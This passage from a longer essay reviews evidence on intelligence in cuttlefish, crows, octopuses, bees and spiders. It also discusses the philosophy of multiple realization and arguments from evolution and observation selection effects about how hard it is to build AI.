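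Waiting may also come naturally to cuttlefish, which hide from predators by staying still. The Marine Biological Laboratory's *Fast learning cuttlefish pass snacking test* suggests that their patience may be a by-product of how they look for food. If so, it might be a hunting habit rather than a general ability to resist temptation. But the cuttlefish waited only when a symbol they had learned showed that waiting would be rewarded, so the habit was at least flexible.

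### Crows as toolmakers

Crows are much more closely related to humans than octopuses are, and the evidence that they can solve problems is stronger. In the wild, New Caledonian crows make hooked tools from twigs and use them to pull insects out of holes. In 2002 Alex Weir, Jackie Chappell and Alex Kacelnik gave a captive crow named Betty a straight piece of wire and a small bucket of food at the bottom of a tube. In nine of ten valid trials she bent the wire into a hook and lifted out the bucket, although nobody had trained her to.

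When a crow named Betty bent a piece of wire to make a tool, many people took it as a flash of insight. But in 2016, Christian Rutz and colleagues reported that wild-caught crows of the same species often bend twigs when they make tools, so Betty may have been applying an ordinary crow technique to wire.

A test from 2018 is harder to explain this way. Auguste von Bayern, Kacelnik and colleagues gave eight New Caledonian crows food in a box and sticks that were too short to reach it. Some were hollow, so that others would fit inside them. Four of the crows joined sticks and used the longer tool to push out the food, without having seen anyone do it. They may have joined the first pieces partly by chance while handling them, but they could use the result for a purpose.

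It is less clear whether crows plan. They sometimes select a tool they will need later, but researchers still disagree about whether this means crows can picture a future need (Barton and Barrett, 2025, *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*). Simpler explanations may also fit this behaviour.

### A forebrain without layers

In mammals, the outer part of the forebrain is mostly cortex, a sheet of neurons in six thin layers. Mallatt and Feinberg (2021), in *Multiple Routes to Animal Consciousness*, explain that the equivalent neurons in birds form clusters and thick bands spread throughout the forebrain. Researchers took more than a century to work out which parts correspond. The prefrontal cortex, the region for high-level thinking, is at the front of a mammal's forebrain, while the bird equivalent, the nidopallium caudolaterale, is at the back. Both forebrains evolved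 from the smaller, simpler forebrain of a reptile-like ancestor.

A bird's brain is small, but its neurons are tightly packed. Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues found in 2016 that parrots and songbirds, the group that includes crows, have on average about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same weight. So brain size is a poor guide to how much a brain can do, and a brain does not seem to need a layered cortex to do a great deal.

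Bird and mammal forebrains share columns of fibres that run outwards, other fibres that connect distant areas, and a basic circuit in which an input neuron connects to an intermediate neuron, which connects to an output neuron. Some neuroscientists think that birds and mammals inherited this circuit from their common ancestor, and that it does the same job in both.

In 2025, Eneritz Rueda-Alaña, Fernando García-Moreno and colleagues compared embryos of chicks, geckos and mice and found that the neurons in equivalent sensory circuits form at different times and in different parts of the embryonic brain, which suggests that birds and mammals evolved these circuits separately. Another developmental study that year, by Bastienne Zaremba, Henrik Kaessmann and colleagues, compared cell types in the forebrains of chickens, mice and reptiles. Chickens shared most types of inhibitory neurons (which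 quiet other neurons) with the other animals, but the excitatory neurons (which activate other neurons) had diverged outside a few regions. So birds and mammals seem to have evolved similar circuits partly from inherited cell types and partly from new ones. Both studies used chickens, which are not known for solving problems, so they do not show what is special about crows.

### What counts as a different way of doing the same thing

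The philosophers Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro think that people are too quick to see the same ability in different brains. Their 2016 book sets out four conditions for a real case of multiple realization, which are roughly:

1. Both animals have the same mental capacity.
2. The structures that produce it are different.
3. The differences are in features that help to produce the capacity.
4. The differences are more than the ordinary variation found within that capacity.

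Shapiro uses corkscrews as an example. A steel corkscrew and an aluminium one remove corks in the same way, because the metal makes no difference to how they work. A device that pumps air under the cork is a better candidate for a different way of removing corks, because it pushes the cork out instead of pulling it.

These conditions exclude some famous cases, such as the eyes of octopuses and mammals. The philosopher Mark Couch, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, points out that the two kinds of eye have different pigments and retinas and focus light differently. But they also respond to different light and at different speeds, so they do not do exactly the same job.

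Polger and Shapiro think the bird forebrain fails too, because it has the same basic circuit as the mammal forebrain. Mallatt and Feinberg reply that this three-neuron circuit is too simple to explain much. Even the lamprey, a jawless fish with a tiny brain, has it. In finer detail, the intermediate neurons in birds send more feedback to the input neurons than in mammals, and some input neurons connect directly to a region that helps select movements. Mallatt and Feinberg think these differences probably affect how birds think, but they admit nobody knows the circuits well enough to be certain.

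They are less convincing when they dismiss other similarities, such as the columns of fibres, on the grounds that birds and mammals evolved them separately. Structures that evolved separately can still work in the same way, just as two inventors can independently design the same corkscrew. The 2025 studies are limited as evidence for multiple realization for the same reason, since they show that the circuits have different origins but not that they work differently.

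### The octopus's learning centre

The octopus is a better test, because its learning centre, the vertical lobe, did not develop from anything like a vertebrate forebrain. In 2023 Flavie Bidel, Yaron Meirovitch and colleagues traced the connections in a small piece of the lobe with an electron microscope. They estimated that about 1.8 million fibres bring information into the lobe, which has about 25 million cells. Nearly 90% of these cells, or roughly 22 million, are small neurons that each receive a signal from just one incoming fibre, so each fibre reaches about 12 of them on average. These neurons pass their signals to a much smaller number of output cells.

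The hippocampus, which mammals need for many kinds of memory, is wired very differently from the structure that stores memories in the octopus brain. A typical large neuron in the hippocampus receives thousands of inputs, and in one part of the hippocampus many of the neurons also connect to each other, whereas information in the octopus structure flows mostly in one direction. Both structures store memories at least partly by strengthening connections that the animal has used, but they seem to use different chemistry. The best-known form of strengthening in mammals depends on the NMDA receptor, which the octopus version does not need.

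The philosopher John Bickle looks for the common mechanism at an even lower level. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that fruit flies, sea slugs and mice, whose brains look very different, all use the same chain of molecules to turn short-term memories into long-term ones. Experimenters have altered a single protein in this chain and produced animals that learn normally but soon forget. Bickle expects other mental abilities to have shared mechanisms too, because evolution rarely changes the basic machinery of cells.

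The philosopher Ken Aizawa replies that the proteins in this chain, and the genes for them, also differ between species. Another problem with Bickle's argument is that a shared molecular switch may explain how a neuron makes a change last, but not which connections change or how the animal uses what it has learned. Both depend on the wiring, which clearly differs between octopuses and mammals.

An example from Mallatt and Feinberg shows how much depends on the level of description. Squid and fish both escape from danger by sending a very fast signal along a nerve fibre. The speed of the signal depends on the properties of the fibre:

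$$V \propto \frac{1}{C_m}\sqrt{\frac{d}{4R_m R_i}}$$

Here $V$ is the signal's speed, $d$ is the fibre's diameter, and $R_i$ is the resistance of the fluid inside the fibre. $C_m$ and $R_m$ are the capacitance and resistance of its membrane, which measure how much charge the membrane stores and how well it stops current leaking out. A fibre 25 times as wide carries signals 5 times as fast if nothing else changes. Squid rely on width, with fibres 1 to 1.5 millimetres across. The fish fibres are less than a tenth of a millimetre across, but they have a fatty coating called myelin, which changes $C_m$ and $R_m$.

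One animal grows a wider fibre and the other insulates a narrow one. These could count as two ways of sending a fast signal, or as one way, because a single formula covers both. Both views fit the facts about the animals. Polger and Shapiro take the second view of a similar example about electrical resistance.

### Why the dispute matters less for intelligence

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, since Polger and Shapiro accept that multiple realization sometimes happens and Mallatt and Feinberg accept that it is limited. Mallatt and Feinberg write about consciousness, which they think evolved independently in vertebrates, arthropods (the group that includes insects) and cephalopods, but many of the shared features they describe are just as relevant to intelligence. All three groups have large regions for memory, and brains divided into modules with many connections inside each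 and fewer between them. This saves energy by keeping most of the wiring short. So there may be only a few good ways to build an intelligent brain out of neurons.

Barton and Barrett raise a more radical objection. They doubt that intelligence is a general ability that different species share, since each animal's way of thinking depends on its senses and body. An octopus, with neurons spread throughout its soft arms, may solve a problem by a process quite unlike a crow's. Barton and Barrett quote Godfrey-Smith's remark that the patterns of activity that make up minds are "a lot less 'portable' than people often suppose" and are tied to a particular kind of physical and biological basis.

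This is a good reason not to assume that an octopus opening a jar is thinking what a person would think, but the octopus can still be intelligent in Legg and Hutter's sense. Barton and Barrett allow that people can call the behaviour of very different species intelligent. If octopuses and crows reach their goals by different processes, that is further evidence that more than one kind of process can produce intelligent behaviour.

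It is less clear how many situations an octopus can cope with. Octopuses learn slowly, and most of the experiments used fewer than ten animals. There is good evidence that different anatomy can support flexible behaviour, but neither octopuses nor crows come close to human intelligence.

All of these animals also think with neurons, so they are not evidence that any other material could support intelligence. The closest to an exception is the comb jelly, a transparent sea animal. According to Mallatt and Feinberg, its nerve cells evolved separately from those of all other animals and use a unique set of chemicals to signal each other. But comb jellies have no brain, and nobody has shown that they can solve the kinds of problems that octopuses and crows can.

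## What small animals do with few neurons

An octopus has about 500 times as many neurons as a honeybee. Octopuses and crows provide evidence about how a brain can be laid out, and insects and spiders about how large a brain an animal needs to learn a rule, solve a new problem or plan a route.

### Counting neurons

Exact counts exist for only a few animals. In 1986, John White, Sydney Brenner and colleagues published a wiring map of the roundworm *C. elegans*, whose adult hermaphrodites have 302 neurons. The fruit fly figure comes from a whole-brain map that the FlyWire project published in 2024. Researchers have used both maps to build simulations. In 2009, Frederico Azevedo, Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues estimated the human figure by turning brain tissue into a uniform liquid and counting the cell nuclei in small samples. The honeybee figure, for a brain of one cubic millimetre,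 comes from *Learning of sameness/difference relationships by honey bees* (Giurfa, 2021). The ant figure is a commonly quoted estimate, and ant species vary a great deal.

| Animal | Neurons | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm *C. elegans* (whole nervous system) | 302 | White and colleagues |
| Fruit fly (brain) | about 140,000 | FlyWire |
| Ant (brain) | about 250,000 | commonly quoted estimate |
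| Honeybee (brain) | just under 1 million | Giurfa |
| Human (brain) | about 86 billion | Azevedo and colleagues |

A person has roughly 90,000 times as many neurons as a honeybee and can do far more. But bees pass some tests that psychologists designed for monkeys and apes.

### Same and different

In 2001 Martin Giurfa, Mandyam Srinivasan and colleagues trained honeybees to fly into a Y-shaped maze. A bee saw a sample at the entrance, such as a blue disc, then chose between a blue arm and a yellow arm. Only the arm that matched the sample held sugar water. The sample and the position of the sugar changed from visit to visit, so a bee could not succeed by always choosing blue or always turning left.

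After 60 visits, the experimenters replaced the colours with black-and-white stripes, which these bees had not seen before. The bees still chose the arm that matched the sample. Bees trained on stripes could do the same with colours, and others transferred the rule from smells to colours. Another group learned the opposite rule, to choose whatever differed from the sample. In the tests, the bees were right about 75% of the time (Cope, Vasilaki and colleagues, 2018, *Abstract concept learning in a simple neural network*). The bees got no sugar during the tests with new stimuli, so they could not have relearned the rule there.

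Sceptics suggested that this was only "flower constancy", the tendency of a foraging bee to stick to one kind of flower. Giurfa replies that bees stay with a flower because it has rewarded them, and the sample at the entrance never gave them a reward. Flower constancy also can't explain why some bees learned to choose the arm that didn't match the sample. This seems a good answer to that particular objection.

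Cope and colleagues offer a simpler explanation that is harder to dismiss, based on a model of the bee's mushroom bodies. Neurons there respond up to 50% less strongly, for several minutes, to something the bee has just encountered. When the bee reaches the two arms, the one that matches the sample causes a weaker response. The bee only has to learn whether to approach or avoid whatever causes the stronger response, and this rule works whatever the stimuli are. The model learned at about the same rate as real bees and applied the rule to new stimuli as they did.

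If the model is right, the bees learned something like "choose what you have just seen". That is still a rule about the relation between two things, which is what the experiment was testing for. But people can do more with the idea of sameness. For example, they can notice that two pairs are alike because the items in each pair match, which a novelty detector would not help with.

### Number and zero

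In 2018 Scarlett Howard, Adrian Dyer and colleagues trained honeybees with cards that showed between one and four shapes. Some bees got sugar for choosing the card with more shapes and others for choosing the card with fewer. Bees that had learned to choose "fewer" then tended to prefer a blank card, which they had not seen in training. They chose it more often when the other card had many shapes. Howard's team concluded that bees understand zero as a number at the low end of a scale.

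The next year the same team reported that bees could do simple arithmetic. Blue shapes at the entrance to a maze meant "add one" and yellow shapes meant "subtract one", so a bee that saw two blue shapes had to fly to the card with three. After 100 training visits, the bees were right roughly two thirds of the time with a new number. The follow-up paper *Achieving arithmetic learning in honeybees and examining how individuals learn* claims only that bees can add or subtract one, and leaves open whether they could do larger sums.

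A critic can object that number is hard to separate from other things a bee can see. Howard's team kept the total black area on each card the same, but this makes other features vary. If a card has $n$ equal squares with a total area of $A$, the total length of their edges is

$$L = 4\sqrt{nA}$$

Four squares have twice as much edge as one square with the same total area. Cards with more shapes also tend to alternate more between light and dark (a property called spatial frequency), and their shapes usually spread over a larger region.

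MaBouDi, Barron and colleagues (2021), in *Non-numerical strategies used by bees to solve numerical cognition tasks*, tested whether bees rely on these features. They trained 20 honeybees on Howard's cards, and the bees chose correctly 71% of the time when the shapes were new. The bees then saw cards that all had two shapes, though some had more edge, a larger spread and a higher spatial frequency. Bees that ignored these features would have had no preference, but about 68% of choices followed them. When a card with three shapes had less of these features than a card with two, 63% of choices followed the features rather than the number.

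The same team also built a nine-neuron model that responded only to spatial frequency. It reproduced Howard's results, including the preference for a blank card. A blank card has no edges or alternation, so a bee that had learned to choose "less" of either would choose it.

Zanon, Vallortigara and colleagues, including Howard, defend the number sense in *Stimuli that fit* (2026). They argue that the critics' calculations left out the low spatial frequencies that bees rely on most. When the team included these, spatial frequency no longer explained the bees' choices. Apimondia's *Honey Bees Math Skills* (2026) quotes a more cautious verdict, that some of the proposed visual explanations are "not sufficient".

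This weakens the nine-neuron model, which uses only spatial frequency. It is less clear that spatial frequency explains the behaviour of MaBouDi's bees, because their cards also differed in edge length and spread. *An insect brain organizes numbers on a left-to-right mental number line* describes an experiment that avoids part of the problem. Each bee saw two identical cards, one on the left and one on the right, so it could not choose by edge length or any other visual difference between them. The side it preferred depended on how the number on the cards compared with the number it had trained on. But bees might arrange amounts rather than numbers from left to right, and the same paper describes evidence that bees treat number and size as parts of one sense of magnitude.

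### Counting with four neurons

Even a real sense of number might not take much of a brain. Vasas and Chittka (2018), in *Insect-Inspired Sequential Inspection Strategy Enables an Artificial Network of Four Neurons*, simulated a network that estimates how many shapes are on a card. It relies on the way bees look at things. A bee flies within a centimetre or two of the card and passes over the shapes one at a time, so what it sees is like the view through a small moving spotlight. The four artificial neurons work as follows:

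1. A brightness neuron responds whenever the view changes between light and dark.
2. A memory neuron with a strong connection to the brightness neuron becomes almost fully active after any recent change.
3. A counting neuron has a weak connection to the brightness neuron, so each change raises its activity only a little. After several shapes, the small increases add up.
4. An evaluation neuron subtracts the counting neuron's activity from the memory neuron's. The more shapes the bee has passed, the lower the result.

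A bee that wants few shapes lands if the result is still high at the end of its flight over the card, and a bee that wants many does the reverse. With these rules, the network matched the choices of Howard's bees and did better in one case, preferring a blank card to one with two shapes, which the real bees failed to do. Its accuracy also rose as the numbers got further apart. Researchers often look for this pattern, known as Weber's law, as a sign of a number sense.

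The network does not include whatever steers the bee over each shape exactly once. Vasas and Chittka had to assume a perfect flight path because nobody recorded the paths of Howard's bees. They also expect that a real brain would need tens of neurons to do what the network does, still a tiny fraction of the bee's million, because real neurons are noisy.

This model can be tested by training bees to choose the middle of three numbers. It scores each card without comparing it to the others, so a bee that works this way could learn to choose the largest or smallest number but not the middle one. We would learn more about how bees count from that failure than from another experiment in which they succeed.

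*Numerosity as a visual property* (Bengochea and Hassan, 2023) describes a wider disagreement about whether number is an advanced idea that the brain works out late or a basic property that the visual system picks up directly. If number is a visual property like colour, success with Howard's cards is weaker evidence of intelligence in any animal, including larger ones.

### Rolling balls

In 2017 Olli Loukola, Lars Chittka and colleagues taught bumblebees to roll a small ball to the centre of a platform, where they received sugar water. Some untrained bees watched a trained bee do this three times. For others, a hidden magnet moved the ball, and a third group saw only a ball already at the centre. When tested alone, bees that had watched another bee almost always succeeded. Those that had seen the ball move without a bee succeeded roughly three quarters of the time, and the rest about a third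 of the time.

Watching may have helped the bees just by drawing their attention to the ball and the centre of the platform. The result with the magnet suggests that this explains a good part of their success, because those bees learned a lot without another bee to copy. But simple copying would not explain what the bees did when there were three balls. The trained bees always moved the farthest one, because the experimenters had glued the others down. The bees that watched them usually moved the nearest ball instead, even when it was a different colour. They seem to have learned the goal of the task, and perhaps then took the easiest way to reach it.

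Loukola's team has since adapted the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler's experiment in which a chimpanzee stacked boxes to reach a hanging banana. University of Oulu's *Bumble bees show spontaneous problem-solving in study published in Science* explains that the bees first learned that a blue artificial flower meant sugar and that a ball was harmless and could move. Then the experimenters put the flower on the ceiling of a small arena, which was too high for a standing bee to reach but too low for it to fly. Almost three quarters of the bees rolled the ball under the flower and climbed onto the ball, according to Michigan Public's *Bumblebees have tiny brains but they can solve problems like chimps* (2026).

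Bumblebees like rolling balls, and Loukola accepts that in this first test they might have succeeded by chance while playing. In a later test, the bees couldn't see the flower from where the ball started because a barrier blocked their view, and about 80% still succeeded. This makes it unlikely that they were just steering towards something blue.

Some bees had already moved a ball to get at sugar before the test, though, according to *Data and code for: Spontaneous problem-solving in bumblebees* (2026), the description published with the results. For those bees, the new part was where to put the ball and what to do with it. The description also has an entry for whether each bee went back to look between pushes. A bee that kept checking could manage with a short memory and a series of small corrections, without picturing the solution in advance.

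### A box that no bee opened alone

In *Bumblebees acquire alternative puzzle-box solutions via social learning* (2023), Bridges, MaBouDi and colleagues gave bumblebees a box with sugar under a lid that rotated when a bee pushed a tab. Trained bees spread the technique through their colonies, but some bees also worked it out for themselves, so the team made the box harder a year later.

In the new version, a blue tab blocked the red tab that opened the lid. A bee had to push the blue tab out of the way, with no reward for doing so, and then push the red one. Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024), in *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, gave two colonies access to these boxes for three hours a day over 12 days, and a third colony over 24 days, but no bee opened one. Bumblebees forage for only about eight days on average, so most would never have more time than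 this to find the solution. Even the trainers could not teach bees to push the blue tab until they put a temporary sugar reward beneath it.

The experimenters then paired 15 untrained bees with trained ones for at least 30 sessions. Five of the 15 learned to open the box, although they had never received a reward for pushing the blue tab. Many researchers had thought only humans could learn from others what they could not discover for themselves.

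The same paper suggests that ordinary learning from reward might be enough to explain how the bees learned. Some trained bees pushed the two tabs separately, but most squeezed between them and moved both in a single motion, turning two steps into one. All five learners had watched a squeezer, and none of the five bees paired with a demonstrator that pushed the tabs separately learned. Learners tended to follow close behind the demonstrator, so they made almost the same movements and reached the sugar moments later.

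The sample is too small to establish that the technique mattered. If it made no difference, all five learners would still have been in the larger group about one time in 12. Because people invented the solution, the experiment shows only that bumblebees can learn a skill they could not discover themselves, not that a colony could build one up over time.

### Spiders that plan a detour

Some jumping spiders hunt other spiders and often approach them by an indirect route. In 2016 Fiona Cross and Robert Jackson tested 15 such species. A spider started on top of a tower surrounded by water, which these spiders avoid. From there it could see two boxes, one containing prey, and a winding walkway to each. To reach either walkway, the spider had to climb down the tower, which put the prey out of sight, and sometimes it had to go past the wrong walkway first. All 15 species chose the walkway to the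 prey more often than the other one.

A spider that walked straight towards its prey, or took the first path it came to, could not do this. But a spider that can do it might not need a mental map. In 1999 Michael Tarsitano and Richard Andrew studied where a related spider looked before it set off. Its gaze tended to follow a path away from the prey, and when its gaze reached a gap, the spider looked back towards the prey and started again. These two rules would usually leave the spider looking at a path without gaps, which it could then head for.

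On this account, the spider plans largely with its eyes while it can still see everything, but once it climbs down, it has to remember where it is going. Another experiment by Cross and Jackson suggests that it also remembers something about the prey, because spiders were less ready to attack if the experimenters had swapped the prey for a different kind during the detour.

### When behaviour proves an internal representation

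The spider on its detour and the bee that cannot see the flower both seem to act on something no longer in view. This matters because, according to Barton and Barrett, most comparative psychologists use "cognition" to mean having internal representations, which stand in for absent things and let an animal solve a problem by manipulating them.

Behavioural experiments can show only that an animal acts as it would if it had a representation, and another mechanism could nearly always produce the same behaviour. Scrub jays, for example, search for hidden food as if they remember what they hid, where and when. Psychologists still disagree about whether the birds recall the event, so many call the ability "episodic-like" memory. When an animal passes a test, sceptics can ask for a stricter one, and there is no agreement on which test would be enough.

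*Interpreting insect behavior through the lens of executive functions* describes how some researchers reason that if an ability relies on self-control in people, and insects show the same pattern of behaviour, then insects may have a similar mechanism. This argument calls for care, because the four-neuron network follows Weber's law, as human estimates do, but contains nothing like a human idea of number.

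Barton and Barrett go further and doubt that the search for representations is useful at all. One of their examples is a test that a baby fails if it watches someone hide a toy in a new place but reaches for the old place. A baby that fails can pass if someone attaches weights to its arms or stands it up. That would be odd if the test measured whether the baby has a stable idea of the object, as psychologists often assume.

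Their example is a fair warning against relying on a single test, but better tests can narrow down the possible explanations. MaBouDi and colleagues recommend testing every visual cue at once, and they think transfer between senses is especially strong evidence. Monkeys, for instance, can match a mixed series of tones and shapes to a picture with the same total number of squares, which they couldn't do just by measuring edges because tones have none. MaBouDi and colleagues add that researchers will ultimately have to find the neurons responsible.

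Whether a bee has representations matters less if intelligence means learning and reaching goals. A simple mechanism that works on new cases differs from Block's lookup-table machine, which only retrieves stored answers. The more serious limit of the evidence is that each experiment covers one task. Learning to match colours and opening a box are both impressive for a bee, but they are a small part of the range of problems that people can solve.

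### Why neuron count is a poor measure

In *Are Bigger Brains Better?* (2009), Lars Chittka and Jeremy Niven argued against judging animals' intelligence by brain size. A whale's brain can weigh 9 kilograms and a honeybee's weighs about a milligram, but much of the difference has little to do with intelligence. Large animals have more muscle to control, longer distances for signals to travel, and often bigger eyes that send more information to the brain. Chittka and Niven argued that many of the extra neurons in a large brain repeat the same circuits, which gives the animal sharper senses or more precise movements but not new kinds of ability.

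Biologists have listed 59 distinct behaviours for honeybees, more than the 44 for De Brazza's monkey but fewer than the 123 for bottlenose dolphins. These totals suggest that a small brain can control a wide range of behaviour. They do not show that bees are cleverer than monkeys, because the counts depend on how finely an observer divides up what an animal does.

Elephants are another problem for simply counting neurons. In 2014 Herculano-Houzel's team found 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain, about three times as many as in a human's. About 98% of them were in the cerebellum, which helps control movement, and the elephant's cortex had only about a third as many neurons as a human cortex. One reply is to count only neurons in the cortex. That works better for mammals, but insects have no cortex, and it is not obvious which of their neurons to count instead.

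Barton and Barrett compare the search for the right measure to judging engines by their size or number of cylinders, which may predict how fast a car accelerates but reveal little about how different engines work. Even basic data on insects are scarce. Barrett and Godfrey (2026) note in *Sex‐ and Male‐Morph‐Specific Variation in Brain Mass and Cell Number Scaling* that biologists have rarely checked how an insect's brain volume relates to its number of brain cells.

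Still, more neurons can store more memories and distinguish more situations, and the gap between a bee's one million neurons and a person's 86 billion probably explains some of the difference in their abilities. But no one can infer which abilities a brain has from its neuron count alone.

### How much one neuron can do

Counting neurons also treats each one as a single unit of machinery. In 2021 David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London tried to measure how complicated one neuron is. They fed many random input patterns to a detailed computer simulation of a large neuron from a rat's cortex, then trained artificial neural networks to predict, for each millisecond, whether the simulated neuron would fire.

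The networks needed between five and eight layers to do this accurately. One that worked well had seven layers of 128 units, or about 900 units. Most of the complexity came from NMDA receptors, which let nearby inputs on the same branch of a neuron strengthen each other, so that the branch can respond to a combination of signals and not just to their sum. With these receptors removed from the simulation, a network with a single hidden layer was enough.

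This result supports Cao's point that a real neuron does much more than add up its inputs. If every neuron in a human brain needed 900 artificial units, the whole brain would need about 77 trillion. That figure could be far too low, because the networks imitated a simulated neuron that left out much of the chemistry Cao describes. It could also be far too high, because a network whose design suits the task better can be smaller. In 2023 Aaron Spieler and colleagues matched the same simulated neuron with a model that had fewer than 10,000 adjustable numbers, compared with millions in the original networks. A brain may also not need every detail of a neuron's behaviour to think.

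Four very simple artificial neurons can do most of the computation needed to count shapes, an ability that looks advanced, if the bee flies the right path. This suggests that a machine could match some intelligent behaviour with much less machinery than a brain contains. But each of a honeybee's million neurons may do as much computation as many artificial units, so matching the whole brain could take far more than a million units. Nobody has repeated Beniaguev's experiment on a bee's neurons, so it is not known how much computation a bee uses to find flowers, remember the way home and learn to roll a ball.

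## What the evolution of intelligence implies about building it

Evolution produced every brain described so far, from a bee's to a person's, through random variation and natural selection, without foresight. Several writers have concluded that if this process could produce intelligence, engineers probably can too, because they can plan ahead.

The roboticist Moravec (1976) made an early version of this argument in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*. He compared AI researchers to people who hoped to fly before anyone had built an aeroplane. Birds, bats and insects had already shown that something heavier than air could fly, just as brains show that matter can be intelligent.

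Moravec also explained how evolution, a blind search, could get so far. The number of possible designs grows exponentially with the number of parts, but a search that works in stages avoids trying most of them. Suppose a device has 30 parts, each of ten possible types. Trying every design would take 10<sup>30</sup> attempts. If the device consists of six units of five parts, and each unit can be tested separately, trying every version of every unit takes only 600,000 attempts, plus the work of fitting the units together. Evolution worked in stages, building proteins, then cells, then organs and animals, and engineers also work this way.

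He concluded that nothing that evolved can be impossibly hard to design, and that we should not expect anything in nature to be too hard for our technology to build. The second claim goes too far, since nobody in 1976 could build a living cell from simple chemicals.

Moravec thought the main obstacle was speed. He estimated that computers were up to a million times too slow and that engineers could close the gap in ten years. He thought human-level machines might follow soon afterwards, but they did not. *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976) doubts that even a billion times more processing power would have been enough with the ideas of the time, and suggests that existing computers might have been fast enough with the right programs. Evolution shows that the problem has a solution, but it doesn't show whether engineers lack hardware or ideas.

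Chalmers offers the argument as a second route to the conclusion of his emulation argument:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence, mechanically and without miracles.
2. If evolution did this, we can produce AI before long.
3. So, unless something prevents it, there will be AI before long.

The words "mechanically and without miracles" exclude both supernatural help and extraordinary luck. Someone who thinks human intelligence arose by extraordinary luck can therefore reject the first premise without doubting evolution.

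Like the animal experiments, the argument is about intelligence made of neurons, so applying it to digital systems requires a further reason to think computers can do what neurons do.

### Two ways to argue from evolution

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, point out that people have used evolution to support two different arguments. One is about how difficult the problem is:

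1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If so, human intelligence is not extremely hard for evolution to produce.
3. If it is not extremely hard for evolution, it is not extremely hard for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely hard for engineers, they will probably produce it before long.

The other argument is that engineers could repeat what evolution did. A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidate programs, tests them, copies the best with random changes and starts again. This argument replaces the last two premises with the claim that computers will soon be fast enough for genetic algorithms to do as much searching as natural selection did.

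The argument from difficulty needs separate support for its step from what evolution achieved to what engineers can achieve. Moravec offered some, arguing that human culture was developing new abilities orders of magnitude faster than biological evolution because people share ideas and can predict what will happen in simple cases without trying everything. But Shulman and Bostrom note that someone with enough confidence in engineers would expect them to solve even problems that would be extremely hard for evolution, and so wouldn't need the evidence from evolution. The argument is most useful to someone who thinks that engineers are at least roughly as good at this kind of search as evolution was.

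Both arguments also depend on the premise that intelligence was not extremely hard for evolution to produce. This seems almost self-evident because evolution did produce it.

### Why every observer finds that intelligence evolved

Shulman and Bostrom describe two possibilities. In one, a smooth series of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human-level brains, and intelligent life evolves on most planets with life. In the other, intelligence takes so much luck to evolve that it appears on only one in 10<sup>1000</sup> planets with life.

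People who ask how intelligence arose would find that it had evolved on their own planet, however likely or unlikely that was, because otherwise they would not be there to ask. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only some outcomes leave anyone to observe them. Similarly, a survey of lottery winners would find that all of them had won, whatever the odds.

It seems that we cannot infer from our own existence whether intelligence is easy or hard to evolve. That conclusion depends on how people should reason about their own existence, which philosophers disagree about.

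### Ten rooms or a thousand

Shulman and Bostrom explain the two main approaches with a coin toss. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people, in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand, in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. Nobody can see into any other room. You know all this, and then discover that you are in one of the first ten rooms. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

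The self-sampling assumption tells you to reason as if you were a random sample from all the observers in some group, called the reference class. Suppose the class is everyone God creates. Before you see your room number, heads and tails are equally likely. After heads, everyone is in one of the first ten rooms, but after tails only 1% of people are. So the chance of heads, once you know your room, is

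$$\frac{0.5 \times 1}{0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.01} = \frac{100}{101}$$

The self-indication assumption adds that, because you exist, you should favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. To apply it, you multiply the probability of each outcome by the number of people who would be in your situation. Before you see your room number, 10 people would be in your situation after heads and 1,000 after tails, so tails is 100 times as likely. Once you know you are in one of the first ten rooms, 10 people would be in your situation either way, so the two outcomes are equally likely.

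| Chance of heads | Before seeing the room number | After learning it is between 1 and 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-sampling | 1/2 | 100/101 |
| Self-indication | 1/101 | 1/2 |

Under both rules, the room number is equally strong evidence for heads. The rules differ on whether existing at all was already evidence for tails, and that difference also determines what our existence implies about evolution.

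Under self-sampling, with evolved intelligent beings as the reference class, everyone in the class finds that intelligence evolved on their planet, however rarely that happens. Our existence therefore gives no support to the premise that intelligence was not extremely hard to evolve. Under self-indication, our existence strongly supports that premise, because there are 10<sup>1000</sup> times as many planets with observers like us if intelligence evolves easily. Someone who began by thinking easy and hard evolution equally likely should now think easy evolution 10<sup>1000</sup> times as likely.

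Hardly any evidence could overturn this conclusion. Even if biological evidence made hard evolution look a trillion trillion times more probable, someone who accepts self-indication should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that hard evolution is false. The same rule implies that the world certainly contains infinitely many observers like us if there is any chance that it does. Shulman and Bostrom accept that some people will object to learning so much about the world from almost no observation.

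Self-indication does not favour the easiest possible evolution, though. Intelligence took about 4.5 billion years to appear on our planet, and we see no sign of aliens. Fewer people would find themselves in that position if intelligence usually arose quickly. Self-indication might therefore favour a middling difficulty, at which intelligence takes billions of years but appears fairly reliably.

In a later reply, Chalmers says he is fairly sympathetic to self-indication, but he still relies mainly on emulation and gives the evolutionary argument only a secondary role. That seems wise, since the evolutionary argument's success depends on which disputed rule one accepts. Evidence that counts even under self-sampling would be a better foundation.

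### Why octopuses and crows are better evidence

Under self-sampling, observers are bound to find that whatever their own intelligence required did evolve, but they are not guaranteed to find it anywhere else. Suppose it seems equally likely that echolocation, which human intelligence did not require, arises on 1% of planets with observers or on all of them. Finding echolocation on Earth then makes the second possibility 100 times as likely as the first, by the same arithmetic as the room numbers.

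We would presumably still be here if octopuses had never learned to find their way through a maze or crows to make hooks, so our own existence doesn't bias the evidence from these animals. Learning, memory and tool use evolved more than once among the descendants of the worm-like common ancestor of octopuses and people. This convergent evolution counts against the idea that these abilities needed extraordinary luck once simple nervous systems existed. Shulman and Bostrom also cite elephants, whose ancestors separated from ours about 100 million years ago.

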